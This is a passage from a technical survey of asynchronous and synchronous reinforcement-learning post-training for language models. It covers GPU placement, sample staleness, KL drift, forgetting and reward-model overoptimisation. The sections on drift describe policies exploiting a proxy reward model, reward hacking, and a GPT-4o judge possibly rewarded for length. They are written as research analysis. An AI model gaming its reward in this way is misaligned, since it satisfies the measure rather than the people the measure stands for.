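Human labelling is even slower. At one minute per comparison, one person would need more than four hours to label 256 pairs, and in a strictly online run both groups of GPUs would sit idle during that time. This is one reason to use a reward model, or to collect labels in large, infrequent rounds.

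Finally, the bottleneck depends on how the run divides its GPUs. At 16,000 tokens, the example needs about 3,200 GPU-seconds for generation and 1,660 for training. With five GPUs generating and three training, the phases would take about 640 and 550 seconds, and the step would shrink from 53 minutes to 11. A six-to-two split wouldn't work, because the policy's weights, gradients and optimiser statistics need about 128 GB, and the reward model and reference policy need another 32 GB. Together they would fill both training GPUs, leaving no memory for activations.

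Moving GPUs to generation helps less when responses are short. At 1,000 tokens, using a second GPU for generation cuts the time only from 15 seconds to 10, because each GPU still has to read all the weights a thousand times.

### Where recent runs spend their time

In reasoning runs where the phases run one after another, generation usually takes about two thirds of the time or more. The measurements come from *RollPacker*, *EfficientRollout*, *History Rhymes*, NVIDIA's *Accelerating RL Post-Training with Speculative Decoding in NeMo RL*, and *TAILROLL* (2026), another system for faster generation. The table compares them with the software-engineering agent in *RollArt*.

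| Source | Workload | Generation's share of step time |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, *RollPacker* | 14B; maths, code and judged answers; 16K-token limit | 66–72% |
| *History Rhymes* | maths and code; 16K-token limit | 91% and 84% |
| NVIDIA, NeMo RL | 8B; reasoning | 65–72% |
| *EfficientRollout* | 7B; first 20 steps | 58–71% |
| *TAILROLL* | 14B; competition maths; 16K-token limit | 62% |
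| Gao and colleagues, *RollArt* | 8B; software-engineering agent | 54% |

Most of these papers propose ways to speed up generation, so their workloads may favour cases where it is slow. Olmo 3's developers had no such reason to favour these cases, and generation was the bottleneck for them too. In one representative run, an average step took 1,000 seconds, of which training took 125. Generation would have had to become more than eight times faster before training became the bottleneck.

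For the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, the developers used 20 machines for generation and eight for training, yet the trainer still waited 75% of the time. They could not move machines from training to generation because the trainer already used as few GPUs as its memory allowed, though they suspected a better configuration existed.

The largest agent runs also give most of their hardware to generation. The system that trained Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model, had up to 8,576 GPUs for generation and 1,920 for training. This split doesn't show which group of GPUs waited for the other.

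The GPU-hours spent on reinforcement learning have grown quickly relative to pre-training. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, puts them at about 5% of pre-training's for DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and more than 1.7 times pre-training's for Beam. He notes that reinforcement learning's share of the arithmetic is smaller than its share of GPU-hours because so much of the time is spent generating text.

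Agents add delays that don't involve a GPU. In the *RollArt* software-engineering run, starting the environments (the isolated containers in which the agent works) took 15% of an average 366-second step, and training took 23%. When environments failed to start properly, the average step rose to 513 seconds, and start-up took 78% of the time spent collecting responses, a delay that more generation GPUs would not have fixed.

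In preference tuning with short answers, either generation or training can be the bottleneck. Training was the slower phase in Noukhovitch and colleagues' 8B chatbot runs, and it took twice as long as generation in their 2.8B summarisation run. But *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a PPO step with a 70-billion-parameter model and 512-token answers in which generation takes 30–45 seconds and everything else except weight transfer takes 17–26. The batch has only 128 responses, so each read of the very large weights is shared among few responses. *RLHFSpec* (2025) likewise reports that generation takes more than 68.4% of the time in an RLHF pipeline with a value network.

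Generation can also be the bottleneck in a chat task, as in a reasoning task, if the model is free to think at length. In the *RollPacker* task where a language model judged the answers, three quarters of the responses were no longer than about 1,100 tokens, but some ran to the 16,000-token limit, and generation took 71% of the step time.

### Diagnosing a run

The most useful things to log are the generation time, the training time, and the share of each step that each group of GPUs spends idle. In the one-step schedule, a group's idle share is 1 − (phase time / step time). In the asynchronous 8B chatbot run, generation took 26 seconds of a 39-second step, so the generation GPU was idle for a third of it.

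Timing how long each phase waits for the other, such as when the trainer requests its next batch, is a better way to find the bottleneck than measuring GPU utilisation. Generation can show utilisation below 40% while working as fast as memory allows, and giving it fewer GPUs would slow the run down.

In fully asynchronous runs, a batch may have no clear generation time because responses can span several updates. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), which tunes GPU clock speeds during training, instead counts the tokens the trainer consumes. Neighbouring updates also share unfinished responses, so a short trial of a new setting provides less evidence than the same number of independent updates would.

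If only the training GPUs or only the generation GPUs are waiting, the first remedy to try is moving some of them to the other task. This changes neither the loss nor the number of samples, so it's easier to evaluate than a change to the algorithm. The longest responses are worth checking first, since more GPUs can't shorten a single response that holds up the batch. If both groups are waiting, the cause is probably the reward, the environments or the weight transfer.

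Gao and colleagues diagnosed a generation bottleneck in a production run on more than 3,000 GPUs. The run had five generation GPUs for every training GPU, but the trainer still spent up to 62% of an iteration waiting for enough finished responses. They adjusted the ratio and improved the reuse of cached prompts, which together made the first 25 steps 1.66 times faster.

Small runs have less room to adjust how they split GPUs between generation and training. Noukhovitch and colleagues' 2.8B run used four GPUs, and the only one assigned to generation was idle half the time. They couldn't give generation less than one GPU, so they looked for more work to give that GPU.

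## Does overlap still pay when a synchronous system leaves no GPU idle?

The limit of 2 applies when the synchronous run also has separate GPUs for generation and training, and each group waits for the other. With *shared placement*, all the GPUs generate and then all of them train, so no GPUs sit idle for a whole phase. Overlap loses much of its advantage against this stronger baseline.

### The same GPUs, used two ways

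Suppose that generating a batch takes $g$ GPU-seconds (one GPU working for $g$ seconds, or two for $g/2$), and that scoring it and training on it takes $t$ GPU-seconds. If both kinds of work divide perfectly over $n$ GPUs, a step with shared placement takes

$$T_{\text{shared}} = \frac{g}{n} + \frac{t}{n} = \frac{g+t}{n}.$$

With split placement and overlap, $m$ GPUs generate while the other $n-m$ train:

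$$T_{\text{split}} = \max\left(\frac{g}{m},\, \frac{t}{n-m}\right).$$

The best split makes both groups finish together, at $m = ng/(g+t)$. The step then takes $(g+t)/n$, the same as with shared placement. No schedule can be faster, because $n$ GPUs can do only $n$ GPU-seconds of work per second.

The table works this out for four GPUs, with $g = 30$ and $t = 90$.

| Arrangement | Generation | Training | Whole step |
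|---|---|---|---|
| Shared placement | 7.5 s | 22.5 s | 30 s |
| 1 generating, 3 training, in turn | 30 s | 30 s | 60 s |
| 1 generating, 3 training, overlapped | 30 s | 30 s | 30 s |
| 2 generating, 2 training, overlapped | 15 s | 45 s | 45 s |

Overlap doubles the speed of the one-to-three split, but only by recovering the idle time that separating the GPUs created. The two-to-two split is slower than shared placement even with overlap, because its generation GPUs are idle for two thirds of each step. A small machine may not have a good split. With $g = 45$ and $t = 75$, shared placement still takes 30 seconds. The ideal split would give generation one and a half GPUs, and the best split into whole GPUs takes 37.5 seconds.

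Overlap can therefore beat shared placement only if the work doesn't divide perfectly or sharing the GPUs adds overhead, and both are true in practice.

### Decoding on more GPUs

Splitting generation across GPUs is inefficient because each extra copy of the model has to read all the weights again for every token. In the earlier example of an 8-billion-parameter model and 512 responses of 1,000 tokens, one GPU generates the batch in 15 seconds. Eight GPUs with a copy each would need about 6 seconds, or 48 GPU-seconds instead of 15.

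Training on all eight GPUs would take about 13 seconds, so a step with shared placement would take 19 seconds. A one-to-seven split takes 15 seconds with overlap and 30 without. Overlap therefore makes the split twice as fast, but the result is only about 1.3 times as fast as shared placement.

A shared-placement system could instead use *tensor parallelism*, which divides every layer of one copy of the model among several GPUs, so that each GPU reads only its own part. If this worked perfectly, eight GPUs would generate the batch in under 2 seconds, and the advantage of overlap would vanish. But the GPUs must exchange results at every layer for every token. *HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which generation was faster with more copies and less division, such as four copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, with each copy divided between two GPUs.

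### Waiting for the longest response

Shared placement removes the waiting between phases but not the wait for the longest response within generation.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part II*, a report on Alibaba's training system ROLL Flash, analyse this effect for equal numbers of GPUs. In their model, $K$ workers generate $N$ responses, each starting a new response as soon as it finishes the last. A response takes $\mu_{\text{gen}}$ seconds to generate on average and $L_{\text{gen}}$ at most, and training on it once takes $\mu_{\text{train}}$. The step times then satisfy

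$$T_{\text{sync}} \leq \frac{N}{K}(\mu_{\text{gen}} + \mu_{\text{train}}) + L_{\text{gen}},$$

$$T_{\text{async}} \leq \frac{N}{K}(\mu_{\text{gen}} + \mu_{\text{train}}) + \frac{L_{\text{gen}}}{\alpha + 1}.$$

The second bound assumes the best split of workers. The *asynchrony ratio* $\alpha$ is the maximum staleness allowed, measured from the weights used to start generating the response.

The first term, the average work $(g+t)/n$ in the earlier notation, is the same for both designs. The asynchronous system reduces only the second term, because it spreads one wait for the longest response over $\alpha + 1$ batches. At $\alpha = 0$ the two bounds are equal.

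Suppose 64 workers generate 512 responses, which take 20 seconds each on average but up to 200, and training takes 5 seconds per response. The upper bound on step time is 400 seconds for a synchronous system and 267 for an asynchronous one with $\alpha = 2$, a ratio of 1.5. With 128 workers, the bounds fall to 300 and 167, a ratio of 1.8. Adding GPUs reduces the work each one does but doesn't shorten the longest response, so asynchrony helps more on larger clusters. These are only upper bounds, and the actual times could be anywhere below them, though Lu and colleagues present the comparison as proof that asynchronous training is inherently more efficient.

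Their measurements fit the pattern. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models on maths problems with $\alpha = 2$ and up to 128 GPUs. For a reasoning model whose responses averaged 11,000 tokens, asynchronous throughput rose 7.6-fold when the number of GPUs rose eightfold, reaching 2.13 times the throughput of a simple synchronous system. For a base model whose responses averaged 2,000 tokens but varied a lot in length, asynchronous throughput was 2.24 times synchronous throughput on 128 GPUs.

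The simple baseline waits for whole batches and makes one worker generate all the responses to a prompt. Lu and colleagues also improved synchronous generation. In one test, sending the responses to a prompt to different GPUs cut generation time from 149 to 81 seconds. In another, which discarded prompts whose responses all had the same reward, scheduling each prompt separately with up to 16 extra prompts in progress cut generation time from 125 to 37 seconds. A synchronous system with these two techniques closed part of the gap, so 2.24 overstates what asynchrony adds to a well-tuned synchronous system.

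The gain also depended on how the GPUs were split between generation and training. In a 40-GPU test, an asynchronous system with eight generation GPUs had at most 25% higher throughput than the synchronous baseline. With 16 generation GPUs, its throughput was 28% higher at $\alpha = 1$ and 64% higher at $\alpha = 2$. Raising $\alpha$ further brought no additional gain, and by then the longest responses were no longer holding up training.

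### A shared-placement system that doesn't wait

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DORA*, tested how much of the advantage remains when the shared-placement system also stops waiting for long responses. DORA, a system built at the Chinese company Meituan, keeps several versions of the policy on the generation GPUs at once. A long response finishes under the version that started it, while new responses use the latest weights and the trainer works on the finished responses. When an old version has few responses left, a coordinator reassigns some of its GPUs and moves their unfinished responses, with their cached results, to other GPUs running the same version.

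The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model on maths problems, starting from a checkpoint whose responses averaged 2,400 tokens but ran as long as 30,000. They implemented two shared-placement baselines in the same framework. One was fully synchronous, and the other used *partial rollout*, which interrupts unfinished responses at each weight update and later continues them with the new weights.

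| GPUs | DORA, tokens per second | Speed-up over synchronous | Speed-up over partial rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 H800 | 23,327 | 1.65 | 1.17 |
| 128 H800 | 34,135 | 2.12 | 1.11 |

Most of the gain over the synchronous system therefore comes from not waiting for the longest responses, which doesn't require separate GPUs. With partial rollout, however, a response can contain tokens from several versions of the policy, so the data is no longer strictly on-policy. The GPUs also have to recompute the cached results for unfinished responses after every update.

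In another comparison by its developers, on the same hardware, DORA was 2.6 times as fast as the synchronous mode of Slime, an open-source framework, and 1.76 times as fast as Slime's partial-rollout mode. The published figures imply that partial rollout ran about 1.6 times as fast in the developers' own framework as in Slime. That difference in implementation is larger than DORA's remaining advantage of 1.11 to 1.17 times.

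The same paper shows that generation speed alone can be misleading. DORA cut the time spent only on generation by a factor of up to 8.2, but made the whole step at most 1.93 times faster. In production, on 4,096 accelerators, generation was 3.6 to 6.2 times faster than in a well-tuned synchronous system, but the paper gives no figure for the whole step. Keeping several versions isn't enough to speed up generation. With the coordinator turned off on a 560-billion-parameter model, generation took 2.3 times as long as in the synchronous baseline.

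The paper estimates the possible gain by subtracting the average response length from the longest and dividing the result by the longest. At step 100 of one run, the longest response was 30,720 tokens and the average was 3,536, which gives 88.5%. This is the share of response slots that would be empty on average if all responses started together and no new ones took their place. It's higher than the share of GPU time lost, because decoding steps get faster as the batch empties and the cache shrinks.

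### Switching between phases

Shared placement adds overhead that the equal-GPU calculation leaves out. Training has to keep more in memory than generation does, so it usually divides the model among more GPUs, and the system has to rearrange the weights (*reshard* them) between phases.

If a 7-billion-parameter model with 14 GB of weights is split across eight GPUs for training, each GPU holds 1.75 GB. If generation uses four copies of the model, each split across two GPUs, every GPU needs 7 GB. DeepSpeed-Chat, an early RLHF system, gathers the whole model on every GPU when it switches from training to generation, so each GPU receives 12.25 GB and briefly holds 14 GB. HybridFlow assigns the parts so that each GPU's training weights are already among those it needs for generation. Each GPU then receives only the other 5.25 GB and never holds more than 7 GB of weights.

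Split placement avoids this rearrangement but still has to send new weights to the generator. Sheng and colleagues report that, in an earlier system, sending a 70-billion-parameter model's 140 GB of weights between separate groups of GPUs took up to 36.4% of an iteration. Either placement can therefore spend less time on transfers, depending on the software.

HybridFlow also chooses which models share GPUs. It searches the 15 ways to group PPO's four models, from all together to all apart, for the fastest arrangement. Putting all four on the same GPUs isn't always best. For example, separate GPUs let the policy and value models train at the same time, although in one arrangement the paper describes, those GPUs are idle a third of the time.

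In tests across several algorithms, model sizes and cluster sizes, Sheng and colleagues' system had 1.53 to 20.57 times the throughput of three earlier systems. All the systems were synchronous, so none of the speed-up came from training on older samples. Throughput can evidently differ by much more than a factor of 2 between synchronous systems, so a large speed-up over a slow one is poor evidence that overlap helps.

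### Two engines in one memory

If the generation and training engines both stay loaded on the same GPUs, each leaves less memory for the other. Noukhovitch and colleagues point out that NeMo-Aligner kept its generation engine in memory because rebuilding it was slow. Training then had to use gradient checkpointing, which saves memory but takes longer because it discards intermediate results and recomputes them later.

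*LlamaRL* builds a theory on this. Let $W$ be the size of the weights and $M$ the memory of one GPU. Training needs $4W$ for weights, gradients and optimiser statistics, plus room for activations. Generation needs $W$ plus room for the cache. In the paper's synchronous baseline, both engines stay in memory, and one copy of each is spread over the same $m$ GPUs:

$$5W + \text{activations} + \text{cache} \leq mM.$$

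In the asynchronous system, the two have separate limits and can use different numbers of GPUs per copy:

$$4W + \text{activations} \leq m_t M, \qquad W + \text{cache} \leq m_g M.$$

The paper proves that the best asynchronous configuration is always faster than the best configuration of this baseline. A rough example shows why, if we ignore the activations and the cache and assume that one copy takes as long to generate a response as to train on it. In the paper's model, the GPU time for each phase is proportional to the number of GPUs per copy. The baseline needs $5 + 5 = 10$ units of GPU time and the asynchronous system needs $4 + 1 = 5$, so the asynchronous system is twice as fast.

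This gain comes entirely from using fewer GPUs per copy and choosing each phase's batch size separately. Overlap adds nothing, because with the best split the asynchronous step takes exactly as long as doing the same 5 units of work one after another on all the GPUs.

The proof also depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that the synchronous system keeps both engines in memory and divides them in the same way. HybridFlow already used different divisions for the two phases, and a shared-placement system can also free space by moving one engine's data to CPU memory while the other works, although this takes time. The second is that spreading a copy over more GPUs doesn't make it any faster. If a copy's speed instead grew in proportion to its number of GPUs, that number would cancel out, and with equal batch sizes the two designs would again take the same time. The theorem therefore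 covers only one kind of synchronous system, although the paper describes it more broadly.

The measurements compare LlamaRL with a baseline of this kind on the same number of H100 GPUs, 256 for the two smaller models and 1,024 for the largest.

| Model | GPUs per copy, baseline | GPUs per copy in LlamaRL, training / generation | Step time, baseline → LlamaRL | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 8 | 8 / 8 | 22.45 → 12.22 s | 1.84 |
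| 8B | 8 | 8 / 1 | 22.45 → 8.90 s | 2.52 |
| 70B | 8 | 8 / 8 | 82.32 → 26.19 s | 3.14 |
| 70B | 8 | 8 / 4, 8-bit generation | 82.32 → 20.67 s | 3.98 |
| 405B | 64 | 32 / 32 | 635.8 → 240.8 s | 2.64 |
| 405B | 64 | 16 / 16 | 635.8 → 100.5 s | 6.33 |
| 405B | 64 | 16 / 8, 8-bit generation | 635.8 → 59.5 s | 10.7 |

The headline speed-up of 10.7 combines several changes, and none of the configurations discussed here isolates the effect of overlap. The first two 405B configurations overlapped the phases in the same way and used the same split of GPUs, but the second was 2.4 times faster because it used half as many GPUs per model copy and processed more responses at once. Storing the generator's weights as 8-bit numbers then let each copy of it fit on eight GPUs. The first 70B configuration was more than twice as fast as the baseline with the same number of GPUs per copy, but each generator copy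 worked on up to 64 responses at once instead of 16.

### The TL;DR speed result

The summarisation experiments of Noukhovitch and colleagues have a similar problem. With the 2.8-billion-parameter model on four A100 GPUs, the asynchronous run was 25% faster than the synchronous one and reached the same final win rate and drift. The asynchronous run generated with vLLM on one GPU and trained on the other three. The synchronous run used all four GPUs for both phases, so none waited for the other phase, but it generated with the slow training library. Noukhovitch and colleagues attribute the increase in the asynchronous advantage with model size to vLLM.

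Their timings allow a rough estimate for a synchronous run with vLLM. In the asynchronous run, training on three GPUs took twice as long as generation on one. If generation took 1 unit of time, then $g = 1$ and $t = 3 \times 2 = 6$, and each step took 2 units. With perfect scaling, a step with shared placement would take $7/4 = 1.75$ units, less than in the asynchronous run. If training still scaled perfectly but four GPUs generated no faster than one, the step would take $1 + 1.5 = 2.5$ units, and overlap would give a speed-up of 1.25. The two designs would tie if four GPUs generated twice as fast as one. This estimate ignores the time needed to switch between generation and training, but it shows that the experiment doesn't establish an advantage for overlap itself.

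The maths and chatbot experiments used vLLM in both runs, but their synchronous baselines used split placement and left GPUs idle. The same calculation gives the time for an ideal shared-placement step.

| Run | Synchronous, split | Asynchronous | Ideal shared placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 4 GPUs | 25.5 s | 15.1 s | 12.7 s |
| 8B chatbot, 8 GPUs | 54 s | 39 s | 31.5 s |

A real shared-placement system wouldn't reach the figures in the last column, because generation wouldn't divide perfectly and switching takes time. But it could lose 2.4 seconds per step on GSM8K, or 7.5 in the chatbot run, before it became slower than the asynchronous one. Noukhovitch and colleagues didn't test overlap against shared placement with fast generation software.

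They acknowledge this in their conclusion, saying that optimised synchronous libraries "likely outperform our setup". They reply that such libraries take a lot of work to maintain, as NeMo-Aligner did.

That argument is weaker now than it was in 2024. In GPU tests around the start of 2026, *Periodic Asynchrony* used recent versions of three frameworks, all running on the same version of vLLM. One was VERL, the open-source release of HybridFlow, with shared placement, and the other two were asynchronous systems.

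### Overlap without older samples

*Periodic Asynchrony* also directly compares shared placement, split placement with the phases run in turn, and split placement with the phases overlapped. Its system overlaps the phases only within a batch, so every sample is on-policy. The table gives throughput in tokens trained per second per device. The first two rows are from tests on Huawei's Ascend processors, and the last is from a test on eight A100 GPUs.

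| Model and task | VERL, shared | Split, in turn | Split, overlapped | Gain over split in turn | Gain over VERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, maths, 16K context | 155.5 | 100.0 | 192.3 | 1.92 | 1.24 |
| 32B, maths, 8K context | 48.0 | 46.5 | 77.3 | 1.66 | 1.61 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 488.9 | 628.5 | 1,510.4 | 2.40 | 3.09 |

The 8B result is the clearest example of the baseline problem. Overlap nearly doubled the split system's throughput, but without overlap that system was much slower than VERL, so the gain over VERL was 24%. At 32B, the split system without overlap was about as fast as VERL, so the gain from overlap was nearly as large when measured against VERL.

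The third row is harder to interpret. The split system beat VERL even without overlap, so differences between the frameworks contributed to the factor of 3.09. The overlapped run used three training GPUs for each generation GPU, while the run without overlap used equal numbers of each, so part of the factor of 2.40 may come from a better division of GPUs.

These results show that a system can overlap generation with training, and beat one well-known shared-placement framework, without using older samples. But such a system still has to finish every response in a batch before the next update. While it waits for a long response, it can only train on the rest of that batch, whereas a system that accepts older samples can also start on later batches.

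A synchronous system can fill part of that wait with scoring. *Optimizing RLHF Training for Large Language Models with Stage Fusion* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes RLHFuse, which splits generation and scoring into separate tasks for each response, so the reward, reference and value models can process finished responses while the system is still generating longer ones. RLHFuse also splits training into small pieces and interleaves them to fill the gaps that arise when GPUs pass work along a pipeline. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that RLHFuse raised throughput by up to 3.7 times. *OPPO* also overlaps the stages within a PPO step.

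Scoring early works best when there is a lot of scoring to do. *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026) points out that RLHFuse gains little with GRPO, which has no value model, or when a simple rule replaces the reward model. PPO on human preferences uses both models, so there is more scoring to do while the longest responses finish. Scoring early doesn't speed up those responses, so the paper's own system does this by changing the degree of tensor parallelism partway through generation, while keeping the run synchronous.

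## What do older samples do to reward and to KL drift?

Overlapping generation and training saves time because the trainer works on responses generated with earlier weights. How much this lowers quality depends on two distances, both usually measured as KL divergences.

### Two distances from the current policy

As samples get older, the distance grows between the current policy and the behaviour policy that generated them, so the samples look less like what the model would write now. KL drift is a separate measure, the distance between the current policy and the reference policy. A strictly on-policy run can still drift far from the reference, even though its current and behaviour policies are always the same.

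Drift from the initial policy and distance to the behaviour policy grow at very different rates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that without a penalty the KL divergence from the initial policy grew roughly with the square of the number of PPO steps. This would happen if the policy moved steadily in one direction, because KL divergence acts like a squared distance for small changes. Two versions of the policy $m$ updates apart would then have a divergence of about $cm^2$, for a constant $c$. With a lag of one update, the divergence from the behaviour policy would stay at $c$, while the divergence from the initial policy would reach $65{,}536\,c$ after 256 updates. Real runs don't move in a straight line, so these figures only give a rough sense of scale.

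PPO's clipping limits how far the policy moves from the behaviour policy, and the KL penalty limits its drift from the reference. The training recipe in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, also controls the two distances separately. It ignores a below-average response if the current policy has moved too far from the one that generated it, and it penalises divergence from the reference. Gao and colleagues point out that PPO's limit on how fast the policy changes also makes it drift from its starting point much more slowly, so the two controls are not independent.

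### Drift and reward overoptimisation

Drift matters first because of the reward model. Gao and colleagues introduced the gold-model design that the TL;DR experiments later borrowed. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels and optimised policies against the proxies.

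The gold score rose at first, peaked, and then fell while the proxy score was still rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, this formula fitted the gold score under PPO:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model, and the gold score peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, for example, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of 7.4 and returns to its starting value at about 55. Larger proxy reward models gave better gold scores. Policy size mattered less, and policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

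More preference data also helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grew roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget (here $K$ has nothing to do with the number of responses per prompt). Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, more drift adds nothing. In their theoretical model, ten times as many comparisons raise the useful budget by only $\log 10$, or 2.3. A team that accepts more drift in exchange for speed can't cheaply make up for it by collecting more labels.

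That figure of 2.3 doesn't carry over directly to PPO, because Aouad and colleagues chose among sampled responses or reweighted the policy instead of running reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that PPO reached and passed the peak at a much higher KL divergence than choosing the best of several samples did. They advise against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods have optimised. It is safer to compare KL divergence between synchronous and asynchronous runs of the same method.

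Their result on the KL penalty helps interpret the experiments on stale data. Changing the strength of the penalty changed how far the policy drifted but didn't improve the gold score at any given drift, so the penalty acted like early stopping. They warn that this may depend on the hyperparameters, and later work has found a case where the way the policy reaches a given drift affects the true reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) studies *reference resets*, which replace the reference policy with the current one at intervals. In theory, training to convergence with $k$ successive references has the same optimum as dividing the penalty coefficient by $k$. In the experiments, the proxy reward matched this prediction, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. The distance from the starting policy therefore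 doesn't fully determine the amount of overoptimisation.

### Drift and forgetting

The other reason to limit drift is that the model can lose earlier abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tried to predict how much a model forgets when it learns a new task. The best predictor they found was the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, measured on prompts from the new task. In a small image-classification experiment, a quadratic curve in this divergence explained 96% of the variance in forgetting, regardless of training method. For language models with 3 billion parameters, it explained 71%.

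Shenfeld and colleagues define the KL divergence in the opposite direction from the RLHF penalty, averaging over the original model's responses instead of the new model's. Their version gives heavy weight to responses the new model has stopped producing, so the two divergences can differ a lot when the new model's responses have become less varied.

*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) provides related evidence from models fine-tuned on GSM8K after RLHF. Across a wide range of settings, safety and helpfulness scores fell as divergence from the starting model grew, though they fell less for larger models.

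If drift causes forgetting, a KL penalty should reduce forgetting, but the evidence that it does is weaker. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters with and without the penalty, and forgetting was similar except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. They attribute the lower forgetting of reinforcement learning, compared with supervised fine-tuning, to its use of on-policy data. Asynchronous training uses data that is not fully on-policy, but slightly old data seems to be enough to limit forgetting. Models fine-tuned on responses they regenerated at the start of each epoch also forgot much less than models fine-tuned only on the initial model's responses. Chen and colleagues suggest that asynchronous sampling could work too.

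Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, dispute the link more directly. They trained vision-language models on a sequence of tasks, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. Reinforcement learning caused substantial forgetting, and GRPO's KL penalty slowed learning on the new tasks but didn't prevent the forgetting. They attribute this to the penalty measuring divergence on prompts from the current task, whereas forgetting depends on how behaviour changes on earlier tasks. Divergence on current prompts is a good proxy for forgetting only if the tasks are similar. A chatbot trained on a broad mix of prompts comes closer to this condition than a model trained only on TL;DR's Reddit summaries, so low drift on TL;DR is limited evidence that a model has kept its other abilities.

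### The PPO sweep

Noukhovitch and colleagues measured how staleness affects reward and KL drift without using asynchronous hardware. They trained the 410-million-parameter model on TL;DR with PPO, generating $N$ mini-batches at a time and then making one update on each. Every run had 256 updates, and $N$ determined how old the samples were.

| $N$ | Rounds of generation | Average staleness | Maximum staleness |
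|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 128 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 64 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 16 | 16 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 64 | 4 | 31.5 | 63 |

The win rate was highest at $N = 1$, almost as high at $N = 2$, and lower at larger $N$. The one-step asynchronous schedule has a staleness of 1 on every update after the first, so on average its data is older than at $N = 2$ and newer than at $N = 4$.

They then plotted win rate against drift, and the runs for every value of $N$ lay close to a single curve, so at a given amount of drift, a run on old samples had about the same win rate as an on-policy run. Staler runs had moved less far along the curve by the end of training. Staleness therefore slowed PPO's progress. Noukhovitch and colleagues note that earlier research on game-playing agents also found that stale data slows learning.

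Clipping is a plausible explanation, though they didn't test it. At $N = 64$ the run has only four behaviour policies, and clipping limits how far the policy can move from each one before the next replaces it. This would slow both the gain in reward and the KL drift. Gao and colleagues' KL penalty had a similar effect: it changed how far the policy moved along the curve of reward against KL without shifting the curve itself.

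If this is right, a stale run might catch up by training for longer. The sweep can't confirm this because every run stopped after 256 updates, and at $N = 64$ the gradients may have been too poor for the policy to reach the best part of the curve. The extra updates would also use up some of the time that overlap saves. An asynchronous run with a speed-up of 1.38 can do at most 38% more updates than a synchronous one before it takes longer.

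The single curve comes from experiments with PPO on one small model. Other losses respond differently to old samples, and the methods in later sections for using idle GPUs shift the curve towards more drift at the same win rate.

### One step of lag at 8 billion parameters

In the chatbot runs, Noukhovitch and colleagues tested the one-step schedule on a larger model and a less constrained task. They used GPT-4o to compare each model's responses with human-written ones from No Robots, an instruction dataset. Before RLHF, the fine-tuned model won 31.8% of the comparisons. After online DPO, the synchronous and asynchronous models both won 57.2%, with similar reward-model scores and KL divergence throughout training. With PPO, the synchronous model won 53.0% and the asynchronous one 52.6%. KL divergence spiked in both PPO runs, so the lag probably didn't cause the spikes. Noukhovitch and colleagues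 attribute them to PPO's instability.

The exact tie for DPO is partly luck, since another pair of runs would probably differ slightly. But the GSM8K runs also had nearly equal accuracy and drift. The base model's perplexity on the trained models' answers was 1.0916 for the synchronous run and 1.0922 for the asynchronous one. The summarisation runs matched at all three model sizes. Together, these results are good evidence that a lag of one update does little harm.

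The GPT-4o win rates are weaker evidence about overoptimisation. GPT-4o also labelled the preference data for the chatbot's reward model, so a policy that learned to exploit GPT-4o's preferences would win more comparisons. The DPO models' responses averaged almost 290 tokens, against 180 for the human responses, and a judge that favours length would reward this. Both schedules could exploit such a bias equally, so the comparison between them is still fair.

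### What perplexity leaves out

On TL;DR and GSM8K, the claim of equal drift depends on perplexity, whose logarithm is the KL divergence plus the policy's entropy.

The problem is already visible before RLHF, when the policy and the reference are the same model. The KL divergence between them is zero, but the measured perplexities were 1.075, 1.071 and 1.068 for the three model sizes.

A prompt with only two possible responses shows how misleading this can be. Suppose the reference gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3.

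| Policy | Entropy | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.3), same as reference | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1.84 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.36 | 1.43 | 0.36 |
| (0.3, 0.7) | 0.61 | 0.95 | 2.59 | 0.34 |

A policy that always gives the first response has drifted by 0.36, but its log-perplexity has fallen from 0.61 to 0.36, as if it had moved closer to the reference. A policy that swaps the two probabilities has drifted by about the same amount, but its perplexity has risen sharply. The proxy detects a change in which responses the model prefers but can miss a loss of variety. The KL direction that Shenfeld and colleagues use would instead be infinite for the first policy, because that policy never produces a response that the reference gives 30% of the time.

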